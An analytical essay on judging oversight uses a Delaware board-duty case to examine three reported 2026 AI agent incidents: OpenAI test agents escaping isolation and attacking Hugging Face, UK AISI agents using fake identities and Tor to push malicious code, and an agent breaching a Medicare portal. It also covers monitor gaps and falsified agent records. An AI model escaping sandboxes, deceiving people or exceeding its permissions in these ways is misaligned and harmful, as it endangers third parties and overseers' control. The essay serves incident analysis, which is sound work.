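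In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued after listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019) summarises the shareholder's claims that two executives ignored the risk of contamination and that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. According to the complaint, managers received worrying reports, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. Blue Bell replied that it followed the food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed because neither point showed that the directors had tried to monitor the company's most important risk. *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) notes that leaving compliance entirely to managers may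 itself be a failure of oversight. The court ruled before any trial, so it assumed that the allegations were true and did not decide whether the directors were liable.

All three lawsuits followed a bad result, and the judges distinguished the companies by what their directors had done beforehand. If the allegations against Blue Bell were accurate, an evaluator could have found the same gap in oversight a year before the outbreak, when no shareholder had a reason to sue.

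The test sets a low bar, however. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) quotes the court's summary that a board must make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try", and that directors have great discretion over the design of the oversight system. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) says this is still true after *Marchand*. Directors who sincerely set up a mediocre system would pass, so a failure is much more informative than a pass, as with a checklist.

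### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

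Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. The table is based on OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Warning sign | Who saw it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | The leaders of the July response were still unaware of the board |
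| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, traced to a hacking test and its message board | On-call staff | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared server, which had crashed | Incident responders | They rebuilt the server and blocked the known weaknesses, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials on internal systems | Incident responders | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

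Srivastava divides an overseer's job into detecting a failure, acting in time and containing it. Oversight broke down at different steps in this case. On 27 June, staff detected the problem but did not stop it. On 5 July, they detected it and acted but did not contain it, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of 8 July. OpenAI then failed to detect the renewed activity for more than 11 days. By the time of the 19 July alert, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

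That alert was also about something else, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first staff had no reason to link it to Hugging Face. They made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asking the company to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already replaced them. OpenAI's discovery of its own role therefore depended partly on the victim's investigation.

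Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it. The complaint against Blue Bell described a similar gap between what managers and directors knew. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its directors saw these warnings, so the account does not by itself point to the conscious neglect that Delaware's courts look for. A company's staff can oversee its work poorly without its directors breaching their duty.

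### Whether an earlier response would have prevented the attack

An investigator who criticises the decision of 27 June has to say what the staff should have done instead. Stopping that one test might have changed little, since OpenAI would probably have started others. The repairs of 5 July kept the agents off the internet only until they found another weakness. Suspending all such tests until someone understood why agents were cooperating would have been much more likely to work. The staff would have had to combine what they knew with what another team had seen in May to see the need for that.

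They would also have needed the authority to do it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this was not always obvious.

OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that describe some early signals slightly differently. The technical report states that the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that they "should have". The second wording goes beyond what was possible and judges how people behaved, since it implies that a competent team would have acted differently with the information it had. To check that judgement, a reader would need to know what else the staff were dealing with.

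### What the monitoring covered

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these tests, so they could not have caught anything there, however good they were. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do without them.

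OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, for its review of past runs, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the current monitors benefited from those improvements, testing them on this incident may overstate how well they would detect a new one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many other pages the team would have received that week.

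Paging someone would have helped only if they had acted on it, and on 27 June a correct alert led to a decision to carry on. To address this, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being notified that the alarm is false. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A response within an hour could therefore have prevented much of the damage, provided the alarm came early and staff followed the rule.

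### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's overseers. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. The alert of 27 June fell within those dates, but the parties had agreed not to cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. Even so, the public evidence about who saw which warning comes almost entirely from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question.

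The investigators obtained unusually detailed records of the agents. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They estimate the transcripts captured a little over 90% of activity on the message board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

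There was so much text that the three investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI analysts. These analysts were agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the analysts lying, but say they might not have noticed if the analysts had lied.

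OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that, except where the report says so, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR also acknowledges that concern about a harsh report discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, commented that OpenAI's terms were extremely restrictive and wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

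METR itself has called for broader inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that investigators could publish basic facts sooner with a narrower one. A narrow inquiry is a reasonable start, as long as readers do not mistake a lack of findings about the overseers for approval of their work.

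### Malicious code that an outsider refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who reviews proposed changes, to accept the code.

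The maintainer refused the code. Another member of the public, who also suspected it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but this is little evidence of how good its oversight was, because neither person was part of that oversight. In the three-factor model, they reduced the chance that a missed hazard would do damage. If the maintainer had been busy that day and accepted the code, the result might have been far worse with the same monitoring by AISI. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

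AISI's performance was mixed. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of an alert on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and might have continued for longer if it had chosen a less conspicuous route. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

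AISI and OpenAI both lacked suitable monitoring of the tests in question. AISI responded faster once it had an alert, while OpenAI had at least tried to keep its agents off the internet. The record doesn't justify rating AISI's oversight well above OpenAI's, as someone who knew only the results probably would.

### Delays in the Medicare case

In another incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent entered the portal on 19 June and retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia,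 the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email was sent. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister complained OpenAI had taken "way too long".

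Splitting the delay into stages shows who was responsible for each part. After the breach, about 92 days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government (own arithmetic). The complaint about OpenAI is fair, but an earlier email would not have solved the problem of the unread inbox.

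OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying people. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to notify people even when the company has only partial information. An early warning can be wrong, and investigating it takes the recipient time. But a website owner can close a weakness without knowing why an agent exploited it, so waiting for a complete explanation leaves them exposed for little benefit.

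### Time to detection and notification

These delays can serve as process measures. Time to detection runs from the first harmful action until the overseer notices it, and time to notification runs from detection until the overseer tells the people affected. The table compares the three incidents, with intervals calculated from the published dates.

| Incident | Time to detection | From detection to stopping the activity | Time to notification |
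|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 5.5 hours until staff began stopping the tests; the attack had already ended | Same day as the link |
| UK institute | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | GitHub was told before AISI published its account |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Not published | At least 29 days |

Detection and response times depend on more than the overseer's skill. A crashed server is much easier to notice than one quiet visit to a government website. A fast response also matters more when harm develops quickly. Nine days might be acceptable for a gradual change in the quality of a tool's advice, but it was far too slow for an attack that lasted three days.

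An organisation's average detection time can also look better because it didn't search for older incidents. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents and detect ten of them after one day. The first never finds the other ten, so its average time to detection is one day. The second finds them after 60 days by searching its old logs, which raises its average to 30.5 days (own arithmetic). The second company oversees its systems better, but its average makes it appear about 30 times slower. OpenAI is in the second company's position with the Medicare breach, which Kwon agreed might never have come to light without its email. Evaluators should therefore report both how thoroughly an organisation searched and how quickly it found incidents.

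### A broken link and a failure rate

A single incident can prove that a safeguard failed, but it cannot show how often it fails. The alert of 27 June shows that OpenAI's on-call staff could see a serious warning and let a test continue. This could have happened whether they misjudge half of all serious warnings or one in a thousand. To estimate the rate, an investigator would need to know how many comparable warnings the staff received and how they handled the rest.

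Some findings apply beyond the incident because they concern a permanent feature of how oversight was set up. If monitors did not cover a category of tests, they would have missed misbehaviour in every test of that kind. The alleged absence of any food safety reporting to Blue Bell's board was a similar gap. An investigator can recommend closing such a gap without a second incident. A single mistaken decision is much harder to generalise from, because the same person might have decided correctly on another day.

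AISI reports that agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs in one unusual set-up, which is a hazard rate and not the overseers' miss rate. The runs were also not independent, since most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity and later agents reused accounts that it had left behind. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

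Investigators already know the outcome, which makes the warnings seem clearer than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told about a particular result considered it more likely, given the rest of the account, than those he didn't tell about any result. Unlike outcome bias, hindsight bias distorts the judge's view of what the decision-maker could have known.

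Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs, and the company's own account supports this. But the signs form an obvious sequence only in hindsight. On 27 June, the on-call staff were looking at suspicious network activity from a test designed to make models hack, and such tests presumably set off many false alarms.

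Suppose staff receive 200 such alerts a year and two of them precede a serious incident. Stopping the test every time would catch both, but it would also cause 198 unnecessary interruptions. That might well be worthwhile to prevent attacks on other companies, but investigators who examine only the two incidents will overlook the interruptions. They can correct for this by also collecting the alerts that came to nothing, and by asking reviewers who do not know the results to judge which alerts deserved a stronger response.

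Investigating only harmful cases can also lead investigators to blame the wrong cause. If half of all AI companies were slow to pass warnings to senior staff, and this made no difference to whether they had an incident, inquiries into companies that had incidents would still find slow communication about half the time. Investigators would be tempted to blame it, and could discover the mistake only by checking companies without incidents, where slow communication would be just as common. For OpenAI, there is a direct argument that better communication would have helped, because the July responders lacked a fact that their colleagues had. But complex organisations always have some procedures that work badly, so finding one after an accident does not show that it contributed to it.

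Near misses such as AISI's make the selection of incidents less biased, because investigators can study the same weaknesses without waiting for someone to get hurt. Searching old logs also helps, as long as regulators do not penalise companies for what they find. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day reviewing its data for more incidents.
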